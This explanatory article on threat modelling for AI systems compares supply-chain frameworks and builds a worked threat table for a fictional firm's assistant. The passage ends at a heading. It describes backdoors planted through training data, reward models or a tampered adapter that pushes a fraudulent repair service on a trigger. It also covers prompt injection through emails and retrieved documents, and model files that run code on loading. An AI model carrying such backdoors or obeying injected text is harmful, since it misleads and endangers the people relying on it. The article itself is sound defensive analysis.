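# Threat modelling for AI systems, from building with open-source parts to inference

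## What AI systems are assembled from, and what a threat model does

Threat modelling means working out how an attacker could abuse a system and what its makers should do about it, preferably before the system is in use. It developed around ordinary software, whose behaviour is set by source code that an engineer can read. An AI service contains a lot of ordinary software, but it also contains a model, whose behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers called weights. Most organisations build only a small part of this themselves. They take packages, models, datasets and serving software from others, and each of these components gives an attacker a possible way in.

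### From parts to an answer

Suppose a company wants an assistant that answers customers' questions about its products and can look up an order. Its developers start by installing packages, which are bundles of reusable code, from a public registry such as the Python Package Index. Installing a package also installs the other packages it needs, called transitive dependencies, so the developers never chose most of the code they receive. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) traced the dependencies of 48 widely used open-source projects to 11,508 packages.

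The developers then download a base model from a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face. The download is usually a folder containing the weights, a configuration file, a vocabulary for splitting text into the units the model processes, and sometimes Python code. The base model has learned general language from a huge dataset that the company did not collect. To adapt it, the developers assemble a smaller dataset, perhaps old support conversations labelled by human annotators, and continue training the model on it, which is called fine-tuning. A common variant called LoRA takes less compute because it leaves the base weights unchanged and trains a small add-on file, called an adapter. The adapter works properly only with the exact base model it was trained with, and as Cesarano and Monperrus point out, no package manager checks that the two match.

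The result is often too large to run cheaply, so the developers convert it. The most important conversion is quantisation, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision. This saves memory and speeds up the model but makes it somewhat less accurate. It also produces a new set of weights with the same name as the original. A container image then bundles the application with the libraries it needs, generally on top of a base image someone else published. An automated release pipeline tests, builds, signs and publishes the complete package.

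When the system runs, an inference server such as the open-source program vLLM loads the weights and computes the model's output for each request. If the company also uses commercial models, a gateway passes requests to their providers and holds the account keys. Retrieval software searches the product manuals and adds relevant passages to the model's input. To look up where an order is, the model produces a structured request, and a tool turns this into a call to the order database and returns the result.

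The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance issued with agencies of seven other countries, sorts the components of such systems into training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. The list is adequate, though the manuals in this example are data that the model was not trained on, and an attacker who can edit them does not need to interfere with training.

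### Two stages, with loading on the border

The build stage covers everything that produces a fixed artefact, meaning a stored object such as a dataset, a package or a set of weights. It includes gathering data, training, fine-tuning, converting, installing packages, packaging and releasing. The inference stage covers loading the finished artefacts and running them to answer requests, including retrieval and tool calls.

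Some model file formats allow a file to contain instructions that the computer carries out while loading it. The best known is pickle, Python's own format for saving objects. The Python documentation's *pickle* page warns that a malicious file can "execute arbitrary code during unpickling", when Python turns the stored bytes back into objects. Opening an untrusted file in JSON, a plain text format, does not create this danger by itself.

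Code can also sit beside the weights. In January 2026 the open vulnerability database OSV published an entry on a flaw in vLLM, *GHSA-2pc9-4j83-qjmr* (2026). A model's configuration file may name Python modules that come with the model, and vLLM has a setting that lets the operator refuse to run them. From version 0.10.1 until the fix in version 0.14.0, vLLM ran the modules regardless of the setting. Anyone who could influence which model folder the server opened, or what was in it, could run their own code on the machine. The code ran at startup, before the first request, and the attacker needed no access to the service.

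The stage of such an attack depends on which machine opened the file and for what purpose. The developers chose the folder during the build, but the code did not run until the production server loaded the finished artefact, which is inference by the definition above. If the folder first passes through a fine-tuning or conversion machine whose software also runs the code, the damage occurs in the build stage.

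It helps to distinguish the point of entry, the stage at which the attacker gets in, from the point of effect, the stage at which the harm occurs, because they often differ. For example, someone who slips poisoned examples into a training dataset can plant a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a chosen trigger appears in the input. The attacker enters during the build, but the harm occurs at inference, perhaps months later, when a request contains the trigger.

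An attack can also begin at inference and affect training, since many companies collect logs and user ratings from a running service for the next round of training. An attacker who has only sent requests might therefore affect the next model. Any count of "inference attacks" is ambiguous unless its author says whether it classifies attacks by where they enter or where they take effect.

### What inspection can and cannot reveal

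Cesarano and Monperrus divide artefacts into symbolic and trained ones. Scripts, configuration files, container images and prompt templates are symbolic because a person or program wrote down explicitly what should happen, and an engineer can read them or regenerate them from their source. Weights, their quantised copies and adapters are trained artefacts. Their behaviour comes from data and a long, partly random optimisation. No single number among the billions means "obey this trigger", so an engineer can read every value in the file without learning what the model will do.

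The usual way to detect tampering is to compare hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from files. If two hashes match, the files are in practice identical. When a conventional program has a reproducible build, an outsider can compile the source again and compare hashes, and a mismatch shows that something is wrong. This check doesn't work for training, because the same procedure on the same machines gives different weights each time. The order in which graphics processors schedule their work and the rounding of intermediate results vary from run to run, and the differences compound over millions of steps. A matching hash still proves that the file is the one its publisher released, but not how the publisher made it. Cesarano and Monperrus observe that an attacker who controls a legitimate training cluster could release a backdoored model with all its signatures valid.

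The division between readable and unreadable parts is not clean. A prompt is readable, but a model's response to it depends on weights that are not. A person can read a dataset row by row and still have little idea what a model will learn from all the rows together. Readable code may also go unread, since the 48 projects and their dependencies contain roughly 392 million lines.

Because a model folder can hold both kinds of artefact, the phrase "malicious model" covers two different problems. *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, uses it for files containing hostile code and for models with a backdoor in their learned behaviour, then concentrates on the code. A scanner can search a file for code, and a file format that cannot hold code removes that problem but does not prevent backdoors in learned behaviour.

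### Four questions

A threat model records an attempt to answer four questions, often paraphrased as "What are we building?", "What can go wrong?", "What will we do about it?" and "Did we do well enough?" In *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024), Adam Shostack, a consultant who developed the scheme, prefers "What are we working on?" to "What are we building?", because "building" suggests that a team must analyse the whole system, including parts it finished long ago and will not willingly change. His last question is "Did we do a good job?", while the Threat Modeling Manifesto, a joint statement by practitioners, has "a good enough job".

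Shostack's preference suits a team that writes its own software better than one building an AI system, where much of the danger is in parts that nobody on the team is working on. One remedy is to identify what the team assumes about each borrowed part and challenge it. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* gives "We assume our open-source dependencies don't have malicious code" as an example of an assumption to challenge. The team needs to ask what would happen if that assumption were false, but it doesn't need to audit the package.

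To answer the first question, teams usually draw a data flow diagram, which shows the system's processes, its data stores, the outside parties and the flows of data among them. They mark trust boundaries on the diagram, which are the points where data, code or control passes between parties or systems that trust each other to different degrees. For example, data crosses a trust boundary when it moves from the public internet into a private network, and code crosses one when a build machine installs a stranger's package.

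Language models add a security boundary that is hard to define. Conventional software can treat untrusted input only as data, but a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and may follow an instruction it finds in a customer's email. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* therefore treats prompt assembly as a separate security boundary.

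Answering the second question requires a rough idea of the assets and the adversaries. An asset is anything of value that needs protection. The assets in the example include the customers' records, the keys in the gateway and the weights, and intangible ones such as the correctness of the answers. An adversary is a person or group with a goal and some means of access. The publisher of a package, the author of a web page that the system retrieves and a paying customer have access at different boundaries and can do different things. Microsoft recommends writing down the actor, preconditions, action and consequences for each threat, which helps prevent entries that consist only of a label such as "data poisoning".

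A threat analysis tends to miss what its diagram leaves out. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tried three threat-modelling methods designed for generative AI on a real company's system, which reads customers' e-mails and writes market reports. Their diagram had 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 outside parties. They compared the results with a list of ten major risks from OWASP, a community of software security practitioners, and found that the methods gave limited support for supply chain risks. The study covered only one system, and the researchers confined the analysis to the processes that generative AI supports and the data going in and out of them. This scope probably explains part of the result, because a compromised package does not arrive through any of those data flows.

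### STRIDE

Many teams look for threats by going through their diagram with STRIDE, a Microsoft checklist named for the initials of its six categories. In a Microsoft blog post, Shostack paired each category with the security property it violates. The AI examples below follow *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026), which adapts the checklist.

| Category | Property violated | Meaning | Example in an AI system |
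|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Pretending to be someone or something else | A service poses as free access to a commercial model and logs the code that users paste in |
| Tampering | Integrity | Changing data or code without permission | An attacker plants a backdoor through the training data |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Denying an action that one performed | Someone switches off the inference logs, and nobody can trace a harmful output to its cause |
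| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Exposing information to people with no right to it | Repeated queries to a medical model reconstruct patients' data |
| Denial of service | Availability | Degrading the service or stopping it | Inputs designed to consume computation slow the server down |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | Gaining abilities that nobody granted | A prompt gets a model to ignore its safety training |

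The last example stretches the category. A user who uses prompts to bypass a model's safety training gets text that the developers wanted withheld, but gains no extra rights on the machine. An e-mail that makes an assistant use a tool on the sender's behalf is much closer to the category's original meaning.

A single attack can also fall into several STRIDE categories. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, describe how in late 2022 someone uploaded a package called torchtriton to the Python Package Index, spoofing a genuine dependency of the PyTorch machine-learning library that had the same name. The installer gave the fake package priority over the real one, so hostile code entered people's installations, which was tampering. The code then sent out files and user data, which was disclosure. STRIDE is useful for noticing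 threats but poor for counting them, and Microsoft warns that it does not replace thinking like an attacker.

### Four meanings of "dominates"

Security writers often say that one attack class, a group of attacks with a common mechanism, dominates a stage. This can mean at least four things: that researchers study the class most, that people report it most often as a flaw, that real attackers use it most, or that it does the most harm. Each claim needs different evidence, and we have no reason to expect all four to be true of the same class.

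Smith and Ingram note that most academic attacks on models rely on calculating how the output responds to small changes. They argue that an ordinary break-in to the AI part of a system is often more practical, provided the attacker already has access to the system. Getting that access may well be the hard part.

Public vulnerability records bear on the second meaning. They describe weaknesses in software products, so they easily accommodate a faulty inference server but hardly a poisoned dataset. They are also a weak guide to what attackers do. In the first half of 2026, the security firm VulnCheck found the first evidence of exploitation for 495 flaws in software of all kinds, equal to 1.4% of the number of flaws published in those months (VulnCheck, *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report*, 2026). The ratio had peaked at 2.7% in the second half of 2023 (VulnCheck, *State of Exploitation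 1H 2026*, 2026). Some of the 495 may be older flaws, and some exploitation surely goes unseen, so the ratio is not the chance that a given flaw gets exploited. Even so, far more flaws are reported than exploited.

Studying real use requires incident reports and observation of running services, and both depend on what their compilers count. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) compared AI vendors' policies for reporting flaws with 320 recorded incidents and with the academic literature, to see whether all three covered the same problems. The incidents came from a public database that also records discrimination and misinformation, so a large share of them may not have involved an attacker.

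Harm is the hardest to rank because the ranking depends on how one treats rare disasters. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz multiply likelihood by impact, each scored from 1 to 5. They give attacks such as weight poisoning a likelihood of 1. They give direct prompt injection, in which a user types instructions that override the system's own, a likelihood of 5. Even with the maximum impact, weight poisoning scores only 5, which they class as low, while prompt injection scores 25, which they class as critical. Microsoft rejects this kind of multiplication for very large services because something that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day. It sets priorities by impact alone, so the two attacks would rank equally if their impact were the same.

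## Published frameworks and where they draw the stages

Experts compile AI security frameworks from the literature, known incidents and their own judgement. A framework helps teams notice attacks they would otherwise miss and use the same names for them. It is poor evidence of how often attacks happen, because it can list an attack that nobody has ever carried out or split one attack into several entries.

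Researchers were analysing AI systems phase by phase before today's language models existed. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020), a study from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, examines planning, data acquisition, training, evaluation and operation in turn. It starts with planning because a team that chooses a pretrained network or a software library takes on its hidden flaws before collecting any data. Later authors have drawn the stages quite differently, mostly because they had different purposes.

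### Four layers of dependencies

Cesarano and Monperrus set out to describe what depends on what, and they sort the software of an AI system into four layers.

The data acquisition layer brings in raw material, labels and cleans it, and produces datasets. Its outside sources and internal settings can both change without a new version number. If someone edits the rule that decides which documents go where, the next training set has a different composition even though the sources and the training code are the same. This layer also includes the documents that the running system searches for answers and the logs and ratings that the system collects from users.

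The training layer turns datasets into weights. Besides training from scratch and fine-tuning, it covers distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one, and merging, which combines the weights of several models by arithmetic without further training. A merged model inherits from all its parents, so tracing its origins means tracing several histories. The software that tracks training runs matters more than a build log does in ordinary software, because an engineer can regenerate a lost build log by repeating the build but cannot recover a lost training record by training again.

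The third layer, integration and inference, assembles the model, prompts, search, tools and output filters into a working service. Cesarano and Monperrus also include quantisation and the tests that determine whether a model may be released in this layer. Both belong to the build stage as defined earlier, so the layers reflect the type of software more than the order of events.

Data preparation, training and serving all rely on shared container images, release pipelines, monitoring tools, operating systems and graphics drivers. An attacker who compromises one of these can reach all three stages at once without touching anything specific to AI. A single release pipeline, for example, may hold the credentials for publishing packages, exporting models and changing the production servers.

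For a threat model, the most useful part of this scheme is its coverage of dependencies that no file declares. A search index works only with the model that converted the documents into numbers, and a prompt template depends on the model answering in a certain format. If someone replaces one half of such a pair, the service often keeps running but gives worse answers, with no error message. The scheme doesn't list adversaries, so a team can use it to find what a compromised part would affect but not who could compromise it.

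### A rule for placing boundaries

Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* that earlier schemes follow the engineers' workflow and so group together activities that face different threats. They instead draw a boundary wherever security concerns change materially because of a change in one or more of three properties: which adversaries can reach an activity, which artefacts it exposes, and what kind of access leads to those artefacts. The resulting model has 32 stages in four layers.

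| Layer | Stages |
|---|---|
| Data (6) | Sourcing, preprocessing, versioning, annotation, synthetic data, provenance and integrity |
| Model (9) | Acquisition, pre-training, supervised fine-tuning, alignment, optimisation, evaluation, packaging, signing, red teaming |
| Distribution (5) | Registry, distribution, dependencies, updates, bill of materials and model provenance |
| Application (12) | Serving, inference, orchestration, vector store, retrieval, monitoring, output filtering, feedback collection, multi-model use, input validation, agency and permission control, decommissioning |

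Their worked example separates two kinds of training that many schemes treat as one. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from pairs of instructions and good responses. In preference training, which they call alignment, people rank alternative responses, and developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the rankings and score the first model's output. Someone who curates data can poison fine-tuning by slipping in bad instruction-response pairs. Evaluators and those who train the reward model can poison preference training by corrupting rankings or planting a backdoor in the reward model. All three properties differ, so the rule requires a boundary between the two kinds of training. This matters in practice because a reviewer may recognise a harmful answer in a fine-tuning set, whereas a reversed ranking of two acceptable answers looks like a difference of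 taste.

The same rule separates serving from inference. End users can attack both, but serving exposes the server's configuration and capacity, while inference exposes the requests and the answers.

Batzolis and colleagues distinguish four classes of adversary:

- External adversaries have no legitimate access and work indirectly, for example through web pages that a developer will collect for training.
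- Insiders, such as a compromised annotator, have privileged access to material used in development.
- Supply-chain intermediaries control artefacts on their way from development to use. Some run infrastructure such as a model hub, and others maintain a software library.
- End users have valid accounts and abuse the interface that the operator gave them.

The classes describe positions that an attacker can occupy, and one attack may pass through several of them. A criminal who steals a library maintainer's password is an external adversary but acts with the powers of an intermediary. Someone who sends a malicious e-mail to a person whose AI assistant will read it is harder to classify. The sender has no account on the assistant and is therefore an external adversary, a class that Batzolis and colleagues associate with perimeter and supply-chain controls. But the defences that matter against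 the sender, such as input validation and limits on what the assistant may do, are the ones they assign to end users. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) avoids this problem because one of its seven classes is for people who control content that the system may later retrieve.

Batzolis and colleagues treat pipeline operation as a separate support structure with 12 parts, because a compromise there can affect several stages. An attacker who controls the release pipeline could introduce a poisoned model, alter the records to make it seem to have passed its tests, switch off the output filters and silence the alerts. Cesarano and Monperrus put release pipelines in the shared substrate for a similar reason.

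They call their rule a heuristic, and they derived the stages from earlier publications without testing them on teams. One of their illustrations also shows that adding stages does not always locate an attack more precisely. They map the malicious files found on Hugging Face in 2024 to a range of stages from packaging to distribution, which describes how the files travelled. The hostile code ran when somebody loaded a file, and for a production system that happens at serving, in another layer.

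### Lists of attacks

Other publications list attacks first and attach stages to them afterwards, if at all. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST (2025), uses only two stages, training and deployment. It also classifies attacks by what the attacker wants and what the attacker controls. For generative AI, the attacker may want to disrupt the service, corrupt its output, extract private information, or get around restrictions on its use. The attacker may control part of the training data, the model's parameters, the queries, or resources such as web pages that the model will read while running. Classifying attacks by what the attacker controls is useful because it separates a user who types a malicious instruction from a stranger who leaves one in a document.

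NIST acknowledges that AI inherits the weaknesses of ordinary software, including its dependence on other people's packages. But its detailed categories cover attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning. An attacker who takes over an AI company's servers using a stolen package registry password therefore falls largely outside them. A reader who treated the categories as a complete list of threats to an AI system would badly underestimate the risk from packages.

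MITRE ATLAS (2026), published by the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, follows the attacker's progress through a system. It sorts techniques by tactic, meaning what the attacker is trying to achieve at that point, such as getting a first foothold. MITRE D3FEND's *AI Supply Chain Compromise* defines one such technique, which covers hardware, data and its labels, AI software and the model itself, and notes that the attacker will sometimes need further access to complete the attack. MITRE D3FEND's *AI Software* describes a single subdivision of this technique that includes frameworks for training models, libraries for building applications and inference engines. This breadth may not matter to an investigator reconstructing a break-in, but a team that wants to know which of its machines is exposed has to work out the stage for itself.

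ATLAS labels each technique with the level of evidence behind it, which most taxonomies don't do. According to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), the September 2025 release, which held 66 techniques, introduced these labels. "Feasible", for instance, means only that someone has made the technique work in a research or academic setting. The labels help a reader separate laboratory results from stronger evidence, but they don't measure how often attackers use a technique.

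The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) lists 22 types of supply-chain threat in four groups. Seven concern artefacts and file formats, such as code that runs when a file is opened. Five concern manipulation of the model, including poisoned data and weights. Another five concern dependencies and distribution, such as packages with misleadingly similar names. The last five are operational and include sending data out and running arbitrary code on loading.

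The first three groups mostly describe how an attacker gets in or what the attacker alters, while the fourth largely describes what happens afterwards. A hostile pickle file therefore matches at least two types, one for its format and one for the code it runs. This overlap is harmless in a checklist, but it means the 22 types are not 22 separate attacks. Chang and colleagues also rate rival frameworks, giving ATLAS, NIST and OWASP "partial" for supply-chain coverage and Cisco's own framework full marks on all seven criteria. Cisco sells AI security products and chose the criteria, so the table is best read as an account of what Cisco set out to add.

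OWASP, the practitioners' community, publishes short ranked lists. The 2025 edition of its list for language model applications puts prompt injection first, the supply chain third, and data and model poisoning fourth. The ranking reflects the contributors' judgement as well as the data they had. The categories also overlap, since a poisoned model downloaded from a hub belongs under both the third and the fourth. OWASP has a second list for agents, which are systems that plan and use tools with some independence. Its supply chain entry also covers components an agent picks up while running, such as tools, so the category belongs partly to the inference stage.

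SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a specification from the Open Source Security Foundation, was written for conventional software and covers the build in far more detail. Version 1.0 identifies eight points of attack. An attacker can submit a malicious change to the source code, take over the repository that stores it, get the build to use altered source, or bring in a compromised dependency. Later in the process, the attacker can compromise the build itself, upload a package that the official process did not produce, take over the package registry, or trick someone into installing the wrong package. Later versions of SLSA regroup these points but follow the same route from producer to user.

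The list suits the packages and container images in an AI system very well. It suits weights only partly, because a model's behaviour depends mostly on data and labels, which have no close counterpart in a route that starts from source code. The list also doesn't cover malicious prompts, because the route ends with the user.

### One tampered adapter in four schemes

Suppose the company with the product assistant downloads an adapter to improve its base model's answers to support questions. Someone has tampered with the adapter so that the assistant recommends a fraudulent repair service whenever a question contains a certain product code. The file contains only numbers, and opening it doesn't run any code.

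NIST's taxonomy classifies this as model poisoning through the supply chain, a training-time attack by someone who controls the model's parameters. The classification makes clear that the danger is in learned behaviour, and NIST warns that a backdoor in a pretrained model can survive further fine-tuning by its new owner. But the attacker did the training and the company did none with this file, so its engineers can't tell from the label "training-time" which of their own steps to examine.

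Hashemi Natanzi and Tang use eight stages: data collection, pretraining, alignment, packaging and supply chain, retrieval and memory, prompting and inference, tool and agent execution, and deployment and maintenance. They list malicious adapters under packaging and supply chain, which directs the company's attention to the download. Protections for that stage include signatures and loading files in isolation. However, their table of attackers classes the person who supplies an adapter as an "adaptation adversary", separate from the supply-chain adversary, and the protections there include scanning adapters and repeating safety tests. The company needs both entries because a signature can reveal that someone swapped a file after publication, but not that the publisher is dishonest.

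Cisco's list explicitly includes malicious adapters, along with hidden behaviour in merged models, so an engineer searching it will find the threat quickly. If the attacker replaced a genuine file on the hub or used a misleading name, types from the distribution group also apply. The list works well as an index, but it doesn't show the order of events.

Batzolis and colleagues have no stage for adapters, but their stages can describe the route. The attacker produces the adapter by supervised fine-tuning and puts it in a registry. The company picks it up at acquisition, may merge it into the base weights at optimisation, and loads it at serving. A customer then triggers the behaviour at inference. This gives the most places to check, but the route doesn't fit on a single line. Their numbering puts the registry after acquisition, whereas here the attacker distributes the adapter before the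 company acquires it. The team therefore needs to draw the diagram twice, once for each organisation.

None of these four schemes covers the adapter's dependence on its exact base model. If the company replaces the base model, it has to test the combination again, even though the adapter's hash has not changed.

### Two stages, eight or 32

A small team that downloads everything has good reason to prefer two stages. They are easy to remember, and the team's options change at release. Before release it can refuse a component, but afterwards it has to contain or replace one that customers are already using. Two stages are too few if each attack is assigned to only one, since the adapter enters during the build and does its harm at inference. Recording the point of entry and the point of effect separately solves most of that problem and requires one extra column.

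Eight stages suit an organisation in which different people are responsible for the data, the model, the search system and the tools, because each group can take the stages it controls. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also show that the word "poisoning" is too broad on its own, since an attacker may poison training data, a document collection, a tool's description or an assistant's stored memories. The team that could clean up one of these often has no access to the others.

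The case for 32 stages is strongest for developers that train their own models. They employ annotators and preference evaluators, sign releases, run updates and eventually retire models, and each activity carries different risks. Retirement is easy to forget, but an old access key may still work afterwards, and someone else may register the model's abandoned name. Batzolis and colleagues warn that organisations that skip a stage are left with the risk it was meant to address.

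Batzolis and colleagues acknowledge that their full model takes a lot of work to adopt. It has 53 units, including the operational parts and nine categories of governance, so they propose adopting it in three steps: first the four layers and the points where responsibility passes between them, then the 13 stages that earlier schemes had not separated, and finally the rest. A company that only downloads models cannot do much with many of the early rows, since it rarely sees what its supplier did. The rules add little help there. Of the 33 provisions they examined from the EU's AI Act and two voluntary frameworks, 11 concern the data and model layers, and ten of those guide decisions, whereas all 22 attached to later points, from the handover to distribution onwards, call for evidence such as documents and logs.

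For most working teams, the rule is more useful than the full list. A team can begin with two stages and split one whenever a different adversary, artefact or kind of access appears. For example, inference server startup is worth treating as its own stage if more people can write to the model folder than can administer the server. A company that labels no data doesn't need a stage for annotation.

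### Adversaries that practitioners rarely meet

A longer list is no improvement if it assumes attackers have powers that real ones lack. Smith and Ingram doubt that many academic attacks would work under operational conditions, and cite a survey that tested part of this objection. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports the survey, which questioned 271 people who work on AI in industry between April and July 2023. It compares the access outsiders had to these people's systems with the access researchers assume for six widely studied attacks: poisoning, backdoors, evasion (altering an input so that a model misjudges it), copying a model using its answers, and two ways of inferring facts about the training data.

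The mismatch was large, with 71.6% of participants saying that third parties could not access their training data and only 6.6% saying that the data was publicly accessible. The usual backdoor attack requires both access to the training data and the ability to submit an input containing the trigger, and only 4.7% of participants allowed both. Researchers had also assumed that attackers had too much control over the data. In an earlier review of 16 poisoning papers, 13 had the attacker alter between 10% and 30% of the training data. Grosse and colleagues used the share of data from public sources as a rough guide to how much an attacker could alter, and found that the 10–30% range was the least common in practice.

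Attacks through queries were more realistic, though not in the form that researchers usually study. Evasion was possible with full knowledge of the model for 4.1% of the systems, and without it for 34.6%. In most papers on evasion without full knowledge, the attacks needed 100 to 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of participants reported a limit in that range. Many more allowed either fewer than 100 queries or an unlimited number.

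Other results from the same survey partly answer the objection. Of the participants, 48.1% fine-tuned a third-party model and 88.8% used open-source code in development. An attacker who poisons a model before participants download it does not need access to their data. Among participants whose training data was closed to outsiders, at least 42% took some of it from public sources, where someone could have altered it earlier. The 4.7% figure therefore covers direct access to a company's own data and should not serve as an estimate of everyone exposed to a backdoor.

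The answers are self-reported and describe only the channels participants knew about, so Grosse and colleagues accept that the real threat may be greater. Their sample leaned towards Europe and North America, about a quarter of participants left some questions blank, and the recruiters turned away people who worked only with services such as ChatGPT. The survey's six attacks did not include prompt injection. The survey is therefore good evidence against careless assumptions about access to training data in 2023, but it has little bearing on the assistants and agents that many companies now run on other people's models.

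NIST also says poisoning is difficult in the real world because the attacker needs control over the training process, but it lists some cases. Users corrupted Microsoft's Tay chatbot within a day of its release in 2016, spammers sent millions of e-mails to mislead Gmail's filter, and someone submitted altered samples of a ransomware family to mislead the malware classifier of VirusTotal, a threat-intelligence service. Because these systems kept learning from what the public sent them, the attackers could reach training through the running service, and the usual assumption that outsiders lack access to training did not hold.

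Defenders of the rarer scenarios can also reply that risk depends on damage as well as frequency. One poisoned base model can reach every company that builds on it, so an attacker who cannot access most companies' data may need to compromise only one supplier. The damage is also hard to undo. Batzolis and colleagues argue that filters and other controls added at deployment can seldom repair a compromise made during training. A company may have to discard the model and everything derived from it, whereas it can often fix a vulnerable server with an update.

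This reply is a reason to keep such an attack in the threat model, but not to rank it first. Almost any disaster scenario looks important if it assumes unlimited access and unlimited damage. Before a team spends much on defending against a poisoned base model, it should be able to say who could have altered the model, what the hidden behaviour would let that person do in the team's system, and what replacing the model would cost.

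## A worked threat model from package install to tool call

Suppose an engineering firm with 800 employees builds an assistant that answers staff questions about company rules, past projects and computer problems. The firm and all the probabilities below are made up, but real companies use the components.

The developers get an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, from a model hub. They train an adapter on company documents, merge it into the base weights, quantise the result and serve it with vLLM. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, sends most requests to vLLM and the hardest ones to two commercial providers. A document index supplies relevant passages, and one tool lets the assistant open and update IT helpdesk tickets.

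### What the firm has to protect

The most obvious asset is the company's documents. They exist as files in the index, training examples and, less visibly, whatever the adapter has memorised. Staff questions are sensitive too, because some will mention an illness or a dispute with a manager. The gateway holds the keys to the provider accounts, and a thief could run up large bills with them. The release pipeline holds the credentials that sign and publish the company's software. The company also needs correct answers and accurate tickets. Availability matters less, since employees can phone the helpdesk when the assistant is down.

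An asset list written from the users' point of view tends to leave out the build pipeline. *Enhancing Software Supply Chain Security Through STRIDE-Based Threat Modelling of CI/CD Pipelines* (Dhandapani, 2025) lists 11 assets of a typical release pipeline, including configuration files, logs and access policies. The firm's employees will never see these, but anyone who can edit the pipeline's configuration controls what it builds.

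The team assumes that employees log in with company accounts, that the index returns only documents the person asking is allowed to read, and that computers on the office network can reach the gateway's administration page.

### Following the data

A build machine first installs packages from a public registry (boundary 1) and downloads the base model from the hub (2). A script gathers documents from the intranet (3). The developers send these documents with the base model to a rented training machine, which returns an adapter (4). They merge and quantise the weights with a third-party conversion tool (5), then build container images for the application and the gateway on a public base image (6). The release pipeline uses its credentials to sign the images and weights and copy them to the production servers (7).

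At startup, vLLM loads the weights from a shared folder (8). The application receives an employee's question (9), adds passages from the index (10) and sends both to the gateway. When the model produces a request for the ticketing tool, the tool acts on the helpdesk system (11). The gateway forwards hard questions to a commercial provider (12). Some of the software on the production servers updates itself from the internet (13).

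The number of boundaries could reasonably differ from thirteen. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) uses eight for a healthcare assistant of similar complexity. One of the eight covers all of "model management", which takes up several rows here because the firm downloads, trains, converts and loads the model in different places. The paper treats every flow across a boundary as a possible attack path and assumes that flows inside a boundary are secure. That assumption keeps a threat model manageable, but a boundary drawn too widely can then hide an attack.

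| Boundary | Asset at risk | Adversary | STRIDE category | Entry | Effect | Main control | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Package install | Build machine and whatever it can reach | Package publisher or account thief | Tampering, disclosure | Build | Both | Fixed versions from an internal mirror | A malicious version already in the mirror |
| 2. Model download | Correct answers | Model publisher or account thief | Spoofing, tampering | Build | Inference | Fixed revision, hash check, code-free file format | A backdoor from the genuine publisher |
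| 3. Data intake | Correct answers, confidential documents | Employee who can edit source documents | Tampering, disclosure | Build | Inference | Approved sources, review of recent edits | Plausible false documents |
| 4. Training job | Documents and adapter | Rental company's staff, or a user of the training account | Tampering, repudiation | Build | Inference | Separate account, signed log of data and settings | An insider with valid access |
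| 5. Conversion | Quantised weights | Author of the conversion tool, or model publisher | Tampering | Build | Inference | Repeat all tests on the converted copy | Triggers that no test contains |
| 6. Container build | Application and gateway images | Publisher of the base image | Tampering | Build | Inference | Base image fixed by hash, scan for known flaws | Unknown flaws in the base image |
| 7. Release credentials | Everything in production | Token thief or insider | Spoofing, elevation of privilege | Build | Both | Credentials that expire after one job, second approver | An attacker inside the pipeline during a genuine release |
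| 8. Model loading | Inference server | Anyone who can write to the model folder | Tampering, elevation of privilege | Either | Inference | Read-only folder, signature check at startup | Flaws in the loading code |
| 9. User request | Server capacity, hidden instructions | Employee or account thief | Denial of service, disclosure | Inference | Inference | Login, limits on length and rate | Slow misuse within the limits |
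| 10. Retrieved document | Answers and tool | Anyone who can edit an indexed document | Tampering | Inference | Inference | Restrict who can edit indexed documents | Hostile text from a permitted editor |
| 11. Tool call | Tickets, confidential documents | Document author or user | Elevation of privilege, disclosure | Inference | Inference | Narrow tool with the user's own rights, confirmation | Harmful calls that the user approves |
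| 12. Gateway to provider | Provider keys, staff questions | Outsider on the network, or thief of the gateway's password | Spoofing, disclosure | Inference | Inference | Private network, secret store, spending limit | The provider can read what the firm sends |
| 13. Automatic update | Everything on the updated machine | Publisher of the update or account thief | Tampering | Inference | Inference | Send every update through the release pipeline | Slower installation of urgent fixes |

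At boundaries 2 to 6, the attacker enters during the build, but the harm occurs only when the service runs. The people who could have kept the attacker out therefore often won't see the damage.

Boundary 5 needs its own row because, as Batzolis and colleagues note, a model may appear harmless at full precision and behave differently after quantisation, so testing the original weights isn't enough. Boundary 13 resembles boundary 1 in that both bring in a stranger's code, but Batzolis and colleagues separate updates from first installation because updates arrive automatically, often without anyone reviewing them. A self-updating program on a production server bypasses every check the firm placed in its build.

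### Boundary 7: release credentials

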